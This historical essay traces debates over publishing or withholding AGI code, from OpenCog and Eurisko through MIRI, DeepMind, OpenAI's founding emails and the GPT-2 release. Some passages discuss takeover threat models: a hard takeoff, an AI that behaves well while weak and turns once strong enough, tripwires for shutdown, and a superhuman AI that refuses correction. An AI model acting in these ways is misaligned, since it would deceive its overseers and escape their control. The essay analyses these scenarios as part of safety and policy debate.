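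OpenCog was also less open in practice than its licence suggested. In *Has anyone here ever tried to contribute to the OpenCog project?*, a programmer recalled that the early code looked mostly empty, with comments explaining that Novamente hadn't yet released the missing pieces. The programmer couldn't compile it and concluded that contributing would mean getting hired or joining the inner circle. Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 that volunteers want running code, and this one left for lack of it. Goertzel (2016) still thought that building an AGI was like building an operating system kernel, the kind of subtle technical work that open source does well. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Linux's developers already knew what a kernel was supposed to do.

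### Rebuilding Eurisko

In 2009 a LessWrong reader in Russia complained that nobody had reproduced Eurisko, Lenat's self-improving program from the early 1980s. Lenat had turned down requests for the source code, and his introductory paper left the reader unsure what the program's main loop looked like. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, the reader proposed writing an open-source version for everyone to play with.

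Yudkowsky replied that he was "glad the source code isn't published" and that rebuilding Eurisko would do humanity no service. Ten years earlier he had imagined a thousand programmers playing with it. Now he thought a Friendly AI would have to modify itself precisely, using an exact theory of intelligence, whereas Eurisko had combined whatever worked. When someone asked whether he really thought an impressive program was so close to a disaster, he answered that each program might be only slightly more impressive than the last until one went badly wrong, and that he didn't know how long the sequence was.

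Another reader went further and called any progress towards AGI a step backwards unless progress on Friendliness matched it, even if AGI was a hundred years away. That rule would apply to most of computer science. A critic dismissed this attitude as "security by obscurity", the programmers' term for relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Asked for a real solution, the critic said, as Hibbard had, that the good side should be as well informed as the bad side so that it could build its own AGI in defence.

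Several readers doubted that Eurisko had ever worked as Lenat described. One called it a "mechanical Turk", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Without the code, nobody could tell whether the program was dangerous, overrated or fraudulent.

The caution had some effect on what people shared. One reader had found a thesis by Ken Haase, who had tried to improve on Eurisko. The reader asked whether posting the link would be irresponsible, but admitted that the thesis wasn't hard to find. According to a later comment in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, the source code of an earlier Lenat program, and possibly of Eurisko itself, turned up in public archives. This is little evidence about the risk from better programs, but both the readers who worried about Eurisko and those who laughed at them were judging code they had never seen.

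### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel ran into the same worry in October 2010, when he wrote about OpenCog on his blog. Commenters hoped the project would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody, and one compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel answered on 29 October. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the belief that anyone who advances towards AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had never found a clear argument for it, so he put one together from what he had heard:

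1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI's design is provably friendly, a hard takeoff will very probably produce something that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

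He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, but it is the least relevant of the claims because programmers don't pick minds at random. He doubted that human values were fragile, since they had changed a great deal over history and came in many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual.

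He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. Physicists keep revising the laws that such a proof would rely on, nobody knows how to turn "safety" into an exact goal, and he suspected that any mind running on affordable hardware would be partly unpredictable. He wanted to build artificial toddlers, game characters and robot butlers, and to develop a theory of AGI ethics by studying how they behaved. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build a guardian to watch over everyone.

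Yudkowsky had already argued to Hibbard that an AI may behave well only while it is weak, which is a reason to doubt that the toddlers would be a reliable guide. Openness creates a second problem, because if Goertzel's team had published its early systems and humanity then voted to pause, anyone with a copy could have kept developing them.

Goertzel admitted that he had no strong sense of how a hard takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI would turn out. He argued that showing a frightening outcome is possible does not show that it is likely. That is true, but not knowing the odds isn't very reassuring when everybody might die. His better argument was about the harm done by waiting. He suggested that anyone who avoided building a beneficial AGI out of speculative worry was "killing my grandma", because an AGI could cure diseases.

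About 55 million people died in 2010, or 0.8 per cent of a population of nearly 7 billion. Suppose that an AGI would have saved all of them. Even counting only people alive at the time, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. His argument is therefore strong against waiting fifty years for a small gain in safety, but weak if a delay of a few years would make a large difference.

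On LessWrong, one reader thought Goertzel had misunderstood the point about fragile values. In this reader's view, the main worry was that programmers underestimate how hard it is to give an AGI roughly human values in the first place, not that it would later drift away from them. Still, Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument seems to have been heard. A post three days later, "What I would like the SIAI to publish", links back to the thread *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea* (2010).

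Goertzel wrote in his post that hard takeoffs worried him much less than "nasty humans" who might get hold of early AGIs and do enormous damage with them. This worry is awkward for OpenCog, an open-source project that was supposed to give an early-stage AGI to anyone who wanted one.

### The hastiest party

In December 2010, people in a LessWrong thread about research careers began arguing about open-source AGI. One called it "a disastrously bad thing" because people who have the source code can launch the AGI as well as inspect its code. If a team publishes a nearly finished AGI, it no longer decides alone whether the precautions are good enough. Every group with a copy decides for itself, perhaps after changing the AI's goals, and "the hastiest party's AGI wins".

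The best reply to the claim that many readers make code safer is that finding a fault helps only if everyone waits for the repair. If nine groups would wait a year for more tests and a tenth would wait a week, the first launch comes after a week, even if none of the ten is malicious. As in Yudkowsky's calculation about aggressors, the danger grows with the number of independent chances of disaster, but here publication creates most of those chances.

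The argument is strongest against publishing code that is almost ready to run, and much weaker against publishing an early, half-working system like OpenCog, although somebody might finish it. Secrecy also doesn't reduce the number of groups to one. If three companies are working in secret, the hastiest still decides, and nobody outside knows there is a decision to make.

The critic suggested a compromise in which trustworthy people could read the code in a controlled place but not take it away. Even that was risky, because a team that reveals it has an AGI becomes a target for spies and attackers.

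A defender of openness replied that there would be a race whether or not people shared code, and that sharing makes it less likely that any one party will get far ahead. The defender's main evidence was that the worst abuses in the software industry seemed to involve companies that kept their code secret. When users of an open program lose confidence in its owners, they can fork it, as the developers of LibreOffice had just done because they distrusted Oracle, the owner of the original program.

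The critic thought this reversed cause and effect, because organisations that mean to abuse their users don't publish their code. The critic also argued that a fork helps people who need good software of their own, but doesn't protect people under attack from somebody else's software. The defender answered that good software helps its owners build defences, and that people without it would be worse off. That is right if there is time to build the defences.

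Before the argument turned to the software industry, the critic had listed four conditions that would all have to hold for openness to prevent a corrupt organisation from getting ahead, and had guessed a probability for each:

| Condition | Guess |
|---|---|
| AIs never reach a point where they suddenly shoot ahead | 0.4 |
| No bad organisation combines the shared code with secret improvements | 0.2 |
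| Competing AIs stay in a stable balance of power at every stage | 0.05 |
| Nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable | 0.5 |

If the four conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1 in 500. But they aren't independent, since a stable balance is far more likely if no AI suddenly gets far ahead. If the other three conditions raised the chance of a stable balance to 0.5, the chance of all four would be 1 in 50. The defender also pointed out that some organisations would almost certainly keep secrets, and still favoured openness. The defender had claimed only that a corrupt winner was less likely with openness than with secrecy. To test that, the critic would have needed a second table for secrecy.

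Multiplying guesses in this way can make almost any detailed argument look very improbable. In the Eurisko thread, the user rwallace had argued that fear of unfriendly AI might doom humanity by discouraging the best programmers from ambitious work. Another user split this argument into six claims, guessed the probability of each, and multiplied the guesses to get about 1 in 50,000.

### Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals

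In February 2012, Goertzel and Pitt gave a more careful defence of openness. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints", and had more faith in the collective intelligence of many people. They cited Raymond's rule that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and added that closed projects stop outside theorists from finding flaws in the design. They also doubted that secrecy would keep an AGI out of the wrong hands, because someone might attack a secret project or corrupt its leaders, or a member might defect for money or power, or after a quarrel.

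Goertzel and Pitt weighed this against the risk that terrorists would use the code to make something terrible. They pointed out that a lot of dangerous technical knowledge was already public, and that terrorist groups made little use of it because their members are rarely good engineers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which recruited trained chemists and released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, is an exception, though it killed far fewer people than it might have. But running a finished program takes much less skill than making a weapon from a textbook. Goertzel and Pitt also considered only malevolent outsiders when they compared open with closed development, and left out well-meaning outsiders who were in a hurry.

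They called their preference intuitive and wrote that balancing the two sides rigorously was "impossible, due to the number of assumptions currently involved". The admission is honest, but it is also a reason for caution, because a closed project can still publish its code later but can't take it back once it has. The best argument for publishing early is that outside criticism helps most while the design is still easy to change.

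Goertzel and Pitt didn't think anyone could guarantee a Friendly AGI, so they suggested nine ways to improve the odds:

1. Design the AGI to absorb every kind of ethical knowledge, including rules, habits and something like empathy.
2. Teach it ethics through experience, in an order that suits its stage of development.
3. Give it explicit and fairly stable top goals, which people don't have.
4. Keep the early rounds of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.
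5. Connect it to the "Global Brain", meaning people, computers and the internet taken together.
6. Build online tools that help people with opposing views reach a deep agreement.
7. Create a community of AGIs that can correct a member that goes wrong.
8. Develop AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics side by side.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

Goertzel and Pitt offered the proposal about agreement as an alternative to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Real people would work out a blend of their values, so an AI wouldn't have to calculate what wiser people would want. They modeled this on a method that had helped to end apartheid in South Africa peacefully, in which opponents explored possible futures together in great detail. Each side had to agree that the result kept enough of what mattered to it. They thought this would be hard to do with billions of people,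 but easier than writing software to extrapolate everybody's wishes.

*Nine Ways* argued for starting work on AGI early because computers and programming tools kept improving. In ten years, the same ideas would turn into working systems faster, leaving less time to work out the ethics. Yudkowsky had also argued in 2001 that faster computers favour careless builders, but concluded that people should work on Friendliness first. In a LessWrong thread on the paper, one reader found the proposal shaky and noted, correctly, that it suited Goertzel's own interests, although that doesn't make it wrong.

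The larger problem is that most of the nine are features of one particular AGI. Anyone who copied OpenCog could leave out the ethical teaching, the stable goals and the slow self-improvement. Of the nine, only a community of AGIs offers some protection against such a copy. Goertzel and Pitt compared this community to file-sharing networks and Bitcoin, where one dishonest participant can hardly overpower the rest. They admitted that the community would not protect anyone if a single member went through a hard takeoff.

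### Bans and the "AGI Sputnik" moment

Goertzel and Pitt thought governments were unlikely to help by banning AGI. They defined an "AGI Sputnik" moment as an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI was coming soon, as the first satellite had made space travel seem real.

After the Sputnik moment, they argued, the benefits of AGI would be so obvious that even if some countries banned it, others would carry on. The technology would also advance much faster than the negotiations. Cheating would be hard to detect, since an AI project has no equivalent of a nuclear test that other countries can observe from a distance. A failed ban might be worse than none, because it would push the work towards rogue states that cared less about ethics. The one exception they allowed was that if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment, governments might have time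 to agree on treaties.

Goertzel and Pitt argued that before that moment, nobody would know what to ban. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on a test for progress towards AGI, and ordinary AI was already part of search engines, trading systems and military logistics. Goertzel and Pitt couldn't imagine the US government forcing Google back to the search technology of 1997 or limiting the IQ of video game characters.

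The person who posted the paper on LessWrong called this criticism of regulation pretty convincing, and another commenter thought the closest example was the government's abandoned attempt to restrict cryptography.

The argument works well against a ban on anything that might lead to AGI, but less well against narrower rules. Hibbard's draft law of 2003, for example, covered only very fast machines, so its inspectors wouldn't have had to look for general intelligence in video games. Goertzel and Pitt didn't consider that if AGI needs very large computers, a government can look for those.

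### An AI to police AI

A machine might be able to hold back AGI even if governments can't. In 2011 Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited AGI that would keep things under control while people worked out how to have a good Singularity. He developed the idea in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Nanny described there has mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, and might delay the Singularity or prevent it forever.

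In the version he described with Pitt, the Nanny would let ordinary science continue but forcibly stop anyone from prematurely building advanced AGI, nanotechnology or radically enhanced brains. It would have no inclination to change or reproduce itself. The entry *Nanny AI* adds that it would reinterpret its goals when people asked it to and would hand over power to another AI at a set time. Yudkowsky's Sysop had no set time for giving up power.

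The Nanny proposal sits oddly in a paper that begins by distrusting elites. Some group would have to build the Nanny, choose its goals and connect it to the world's cameras, and people who distrusted that group would have no way to resist. Goertzel and Pitt asked how the Nanny could come to power ethically, but had no answer. Although their paper favoured open source, they also raised the hastiest-party argument, foreseeing that one team might build a Nanny while another hurried to launch a self-improving AGI, "each team using a separate forked version of the same codebase".

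Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. They were right about much of this, since the Nanny would need reliable goals and more power than any government. But a Nanny that never rewrites itself avoids one of the hardest problems, which is keeping an AI's goals the same through many rounds of self-improvement. Without improving itself, though, it would have to catch every rival before one improved enough to become too strong for it.

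### Facts and trust

The two camps were still talking to each other in 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), which began that January, SIAI's director opened by listing points on which he and Goertzel agreed, including that humanity was on a risky course.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about facts, above all the speed of a takeoff. Goertzel accepted that anyone who fully believed the Scary Idea should neither build AGIs nor publish papers on how to build them. On the other side, the person who posted *Nine Ways* on LessWrong thought its approach could work if there was no hard takeoff and no large stock of computing power waiting for the right software. Evidence about takeoffs could therefore have changed minds in both camps. They also disagreed about whether people can learn anything about strong AIs from weak ones, a question that experiments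 might at least partly answer.

Better estimates of takeoff speed would not remove distrust of the builders. A fast takeoff would give a small secret group more power, which makes Hibbard's worry about corrupt agents more serious, but it might also make publication fatal. Someone who believes both things would still have to decide whether to trust one group completely or to trust every stranger with a copy.

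In the December 2010 thread, one reader wrote that alarm bells should ring whenever somebody asks for trust, and recalled that in *The Lord of the Rings* Gollum had given Frodo private assurances. Another replied sarcastically that Frodo should have found a way to copy the Ring for everybody in Middle-earth. Frodo planned to destroy the Ring, but neither reader proposed doing the same with AGI.

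## How the arguments reached the safety organisations and AI companies, 2010 to 2019

In 2010, while Goertzel and SIAI were still arguing about whether to publish AGI code, Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in London to build AGI. Legg had worked for Goertzel and had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence". His co-founders were Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, and Mustafa Suleyman.

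### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Legg had been part of these communities for about ten years. He had worked at Webmind, disagreed with Yudkowsky about proofs of friendliness, and won a $10,000 prize from SIAI's Canadian affiliate for his research. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease.

DeepMind's first funding came through the same circles. In August 2010 Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference, and got to know Peter Thiel there. Thiel had been giving money to SIAI for years, and his firm became one of DeepMind's first investors, as Cade Metz describes in *Genius Makers* (2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also supported SIAI and invested in DeepMind. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone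 else" and had helped DeepMind get funded.

Founders' statements and investments document this route, but they show only that SIAI's network helped to start the company, not that the investors agreed with SIAI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, had heard Thiel speak at the summits and suspected that Thiel disagreed with SIAI, because Thiel seemed to think that faster innovation was good in general.

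Any influence on how DeepMind handled secrecy and power is harder to trace. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders insisted on an ethics board. This fits Legg's fears, but worried scientists might have asked for one without having read any posts on SL4. DeepMind published many of its results without making its systems open source, so it followed neither Goertzel's policy nor SIAI's.

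### Karnofsky's objections and the turn to mathematics

Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog (2010) that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that SIAI was not a strong choice for donors. The following year he discussed this with Tallinn in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn wanted SIAI to develop safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that the value of such tools was hard to assess so far in advance, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern.

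In May 2012 Karnofsky set out three main objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In one of them, he asked readers to imagine that SIAI had built an AGI with what it believed was a Friendly goal, and that a hundred of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of a disaster above 90 per cent if SIAI switched the AGI on, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted Wei Dai, who had noted that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong.

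Karnofsky also thought SIAI had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. He argued that an AGI run as a tool could help people study the safety of agents before anyone built one. His third objection was that SIAI's whole scenario depended on a sudden jump to AGI, which he considered unlikely.

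The second objection is weaker if a careful team publishes a powerful tool, because a stranger could turn it into an agent. By Karnofsky's own description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating an answer and differ only in what the program does with it. The stranger could therefore replace the step that displays the answer with one that acts on it. Karnofsky considered programmers who would do this to gain power quickly. He expected them to ignore any theory of Friendliness, and concluded that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

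SIAI was asking donors to trust a small team with the future of the world. Karnofsky's main complaint was that the team was overconfident, not that it was secretive. It claimed special insight into rational thinking without any achievement to prove it, had few impressive endorsements, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. He suggested that SIAI test itself by developing harmless innovations that outsiders would recognise, preferably ones that made money. This advice was reasonable for most organisations but awkward for SIAI, which believed its best ideas might be dangerous to release.

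Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones SIAI had never clearly answered. Within a year the institute had renamed itself MIRI and handed its rationality training to a separate organisation and the summit to Singularity University. MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach, which Oxford and Cambridge could do with more prestige, and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. One problem was how an AI could trust a modified version of itself, given that a logical system generally can't prove its own reliability.

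One of MIRI's reasons was that a mathematician can start on a clearly stated problem without first accepting any claims about superintelligence. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearance. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute released about as much Friendly AI research that year as in all previous years combined.

This looks like a response to Karnofsky, since outsiders can check a proof, but only the timing and Muehlhauser's reply suggest a connection. MIRI's announcement didn't mention him and described months of planning with more than twenty outside advisers. Checkable mathematics also doesn't answer Karnofsky's main objection, because a correct proof can rest on a wrong idea of safety.

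MIRI also became less certain that it should build the AI. Muehlhauser wrote in June 2013 that he and Yudkowsky had compromised on new bylaws. These let MIRI create a superhuman AI only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped this wouldn't be necessary.

Karnofsky's own influence is much better documented, because he later had a lot of money to give away. In 2016, as head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, he said he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. The foundation began funding MIRI that year. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

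### From the lists to *Superintelligence*

In its 2013 plan, MIRI complained that newcomers could hardly catch up with its thinking on strategy because most of the analysis existed only in conversation or in disorganised archives. It hoped that Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*, would help. The book came out in 2014 and brought the arguments of the email lists to readers outside them.

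Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world, and whether it would then form a singleton. He thought this likely if the takeoff was fast. He used the race model he had written with Armstrong and Shulman, and discussed Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough to get away with it. Yudkowsky had made much the same point to Hibbard in 2003. To reduce the danger of a race, Bostrom proposed that developers commit early to building superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

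Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also influenced OpenAI's founders. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that it was the best thing he had seen on the subject. Both accepted Bostrom's warning, but unlike him they concluded that they should start a laboratory and give its work away.

### OpenAI and the case for many AIs

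In an email of 25 May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that people could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, should do it first. Vinge had used the same reasoning against bans in 1993, though nothing suggests that Altman took it from him.

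OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), its founders feared what might happen if one person or one profit-making company controlled AI. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that "many" AIs would probably be better than a few. Altman promised that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether this would help an evil user, Altman said that most people were good and that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought one AI vastly more powerful than the rest would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a bad actor controlled it.

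Hibbard had made nearly the same argument for open-source AI in 2008, as had Goertzel and Pitt in 2012. Altman cited none of them, so their influence on OpenAI is inferred from the similarity of the arguments, while the influence of Bostrom's book is documented. The old objection also applies to Altman's argument, because if good and bad users have the same program, the good users need some other advantage over the bad ones.

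Six days after the announcement, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued against OpenAI's plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He began by imagining a group of rich people in 1920 who are afraid that one country will get the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that needs no uranium, can be made from car parts and usually explodes while being built. They send the instructions to every household so that nobody can have a monopoly, and within a week the bombs have destroyed the world.

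Alexander thought Altman and Levy were worrying about the wrong villain. An evil man who could make a superintelligence obey him would at least have solved the problem of controlling it. Alexander thought the more likely villain was "Dr. Amoral", who just wants to finish first. If "Dr. Good" publishes his design during the years he spends testing it, Dr. Amoral downloads it and switches it on without waiting for the tests. A LessWrong reader had made the same argument in a 2010 thread. Alexander wrote for LessWrong too, but he credited Bostrom for his view of the race and didn't mention the thread.

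The argument depends on a hard takeoff and on AI being hard to control, and Alexander spent much of the essay defending both assumptions. He pointed out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans, but humans took only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. On control, he noted that Google Maps still occasionally told drivers to go over a cliff, after years of testing by millions of people. Unlike Google Maps, a superhuman AI might not let anybody correct it.

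He then asked what OpenAI was trying to prevent. If AI developed slowly, he argued, competitors and regulators could deal with a monopoly, as they had with Microsoft. A company could defeat a government only if its AI developed too fast for the government to react, and in that case it would be reckless to publish AI research. Openness was therefore safe only if AI developed slowly, when there was little need for it.

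Alexander's argument is clever, but it passes quickly over the possibility that the takeoff is fast and the AI does what its owner wants. The owner could then rule the world for as long as the AI lasted, which was what Altman feared. Alexander agreed that evil users would be a real danger in this case and concluded that OpenAI should not give them its research. But withholding the research doesn't make the owner any less dangerous. On that danger, he said only that he would prefer constitutional government to rule by Google's Larry Page, but that Page's rule would be nowhere near as bad as extinction. Someone who expects the ruler to be much worse than Page, or who thinks an AI will be fairly easy to control, could reasonably choose differently.

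His parable also assumes that anybody can build the bomb. Dr. Amoral needs a supercomputer, and if AI requires a very large one, few people will be in his position.

### An email about becoming less open

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders within about two weeks. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might be "actually very dangerous", and linked to the essay for some of the more obvious points. Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The exchange became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the newsletter Internal Tech Emails printed it in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

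Sutskever gave a fair summary of Alexander's argument that, if there is a hard takeoff and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, openness helps an unscrupulous person with an enormous amount of hardware. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis had written.

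This is the best-documented route in the history. Alexander took his argument from Bostrom, who had spent years on the Extropians list, and the founders of both leading AGI companies discussed it in the emails. Hassabis was not a neutral messenger, since OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for researchers, but Sutskever answered the argument on its merits.

Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that everyone would get whatever OpenAI developed. Sutskever, the chief scientist, was now planning for a time when they wouldn't, and a researcher who had joined because of the public promise had no way of knowing this. Sutskever wanted to be open in the meantime because it would help him recruit. Yudkowsky had a similarly practical motive in 2000, when he wanted open source largely because it would bring him free programmers.

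OpenAI (2024) published the email in March 2024, after Musk sued, as proof that he had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The quotation in the main text of OpenAI's post ends just before the remark about recruitment. Musk's "Yup" shows that he saw the plan and didn't object, but not what he thought "less open" would involve or whether he would have agreed to the later partnership with Microsoft.

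No court has decided what OpenAI's founders owed the public. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitments to open source and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits. Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Swift (2026) reported that a second phase, on his antitrust claims, was also possible.

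The lawsuit showed how quickly the case for spreading power met difficulties inside OpenAI. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. OpenAI wrote that in early 2017 they realised AGI would take "vast quantities of compute" and billions of dollars a year, far more than a charity could raise. They and Musk agreed to set up a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the chief executive's job.

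In 2016 Musk complained that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever raised the same fear about him, telling him they didn't want a company in which he could make himself "a dictator". He left the board in February 2018. If AGI needed billions of dollars' worth of computers, publishing the code would no longer give everyone an AI, and it would matter far more who controlled the company, much as Hibbard had argued in 2003.

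### Openness now and openness later

In "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017), Bostrom analysed openness more carefully than anyone had in the OpenAI debate. He distinguished between openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, which he thought had different effects.

In the short term he expected more openness to be mostly good. Published code and science spread useful technology faster and more cheaply, and the AI of the time was not powerful enough to threaten the world. He worried about the period just before somebody builds a much more advanced AI, when openness about code and science could narrow the gap between the leading projects. A leader that is six months ahead and needs four months for safety tests can do them and still finish first. If publication has cut its lead to one month, it has to skip three months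 of tests or let a rival win.

Openness about safety techniques and goals doesn't have this drawback, so Bostrom favoured it in both periods. It lets rivals take better precautions and gives them less reason to fear each other. He also noted that whether openness is desirable might depend on whose welfare counts. Faster progress could save people who would otherwise die of disease or old age, while future generations gain more from a safe transition than from an early one. Goertzel had raised the same conflict more crudely in his remark about his grandmother.

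Bostrom's distinction between the short and the long term resembles Sutskever's plan to be open first and closed later. Sutskever wrote his email more than a year before the journal published Bostrom's paper, so the paper can't have been his source, though both men were drawing on earlier arguments. The plan is difficult to carry out because a company has to know when to stop publishing. If it waits until AGI is close, it will already have published most of what its rivals need.

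### Three ways of holding back

In 2018 and 2019 two organisations had to turn these ideas into rules.

| Decision | What they held back | What they shared | Main reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, April 2018 | A growing share of future research | Most research for now, and more on safety, policy and standards | Safety and security |
| MIRI's policy, November 2018 | Most new results, unless somebody decided to release them | Some of its established mathematical work | The results might speed up AI in general |
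| OpenAI's GPT-2, February 2019 | The full model, its training data and its training code | A much smaller model and a technical paper | People might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation |

The Charter made Sutskever's private plan public but explained it differently. OpenAI no longer mentioned recruitment, and wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It also promised to stop competing with and assist any careful project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, for example one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would merge the teams, as *Racing to the Precipice* had recommended. The Charter cites no sources, but members of OpenAI had certainly read Bostrom. The promise has an obvious loophole, because OpenAI would judge whether its rival was careful enough.

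MIRI went much further. In "2018 Update: Our New Research Directions", its director, Nate Soares, announced that it would keep its research private by default. MIRI was trying to design an AI that people could understand from the ground up, and he thought any real progress might also help people build more powerful AIs. He also wanted researchers to think freely, without asking whether each idea was safe to publish. If he was right, Bostrom's distinction between sharing safety techniques and sharing capabilities is hard to apply, because the same discovery can advance both safety and capabilities.

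MIRI's secrecy continued an attitude from its years as SIAI. In 2009 Yudkowsky was already glad that nobody could read Eurisko's code. Outsiders could no longer judge MIRI's research, although a few years earlier it had chosen to work on mathematics partly because they could. Donors again had to trust the team. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the new research had made limited progress and that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about it. It is impossible to say whether outside critics would have noticed the problems sooner.

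GPT-2 was a program that continued any text a user gave it, often quite convincingly. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August 2019, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI hoped the delay would give others time to prepare, and said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and complained that they couldn't check its results.

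In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had therefore gained about six months by keeping its model secret. That is enough time to study a program that writes spam, but not to work out how to control a superintelligence. However, in a staged release, a developer who finds a serious problem can still stop at the smaller model.

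OpenAI cited its Charter when it announced GPT-2, so the link between the two is documented. A link from the Charter back to the email lists is only an inference. People on the lists had mostly feared an AI that nobody could control, whereas OpenAI was worried about ordinary people misusing a weak one. OpenAI could have got the idea of delaying publication from computer security experts, who had been arguing for decades about how soon to publish a dangerous flaw.

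### One ideology?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an independent AI research institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024) that all these connections form a single movement, whose shared ideology drives the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the hope that humanity will spread through the universe and merge with technology, and Goertzel had written a modern version of the philosophy. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the far future.

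Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies back to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, which wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can test an AGI properly because it has no defined task, and that engineers should build systems for specific purposes instead.

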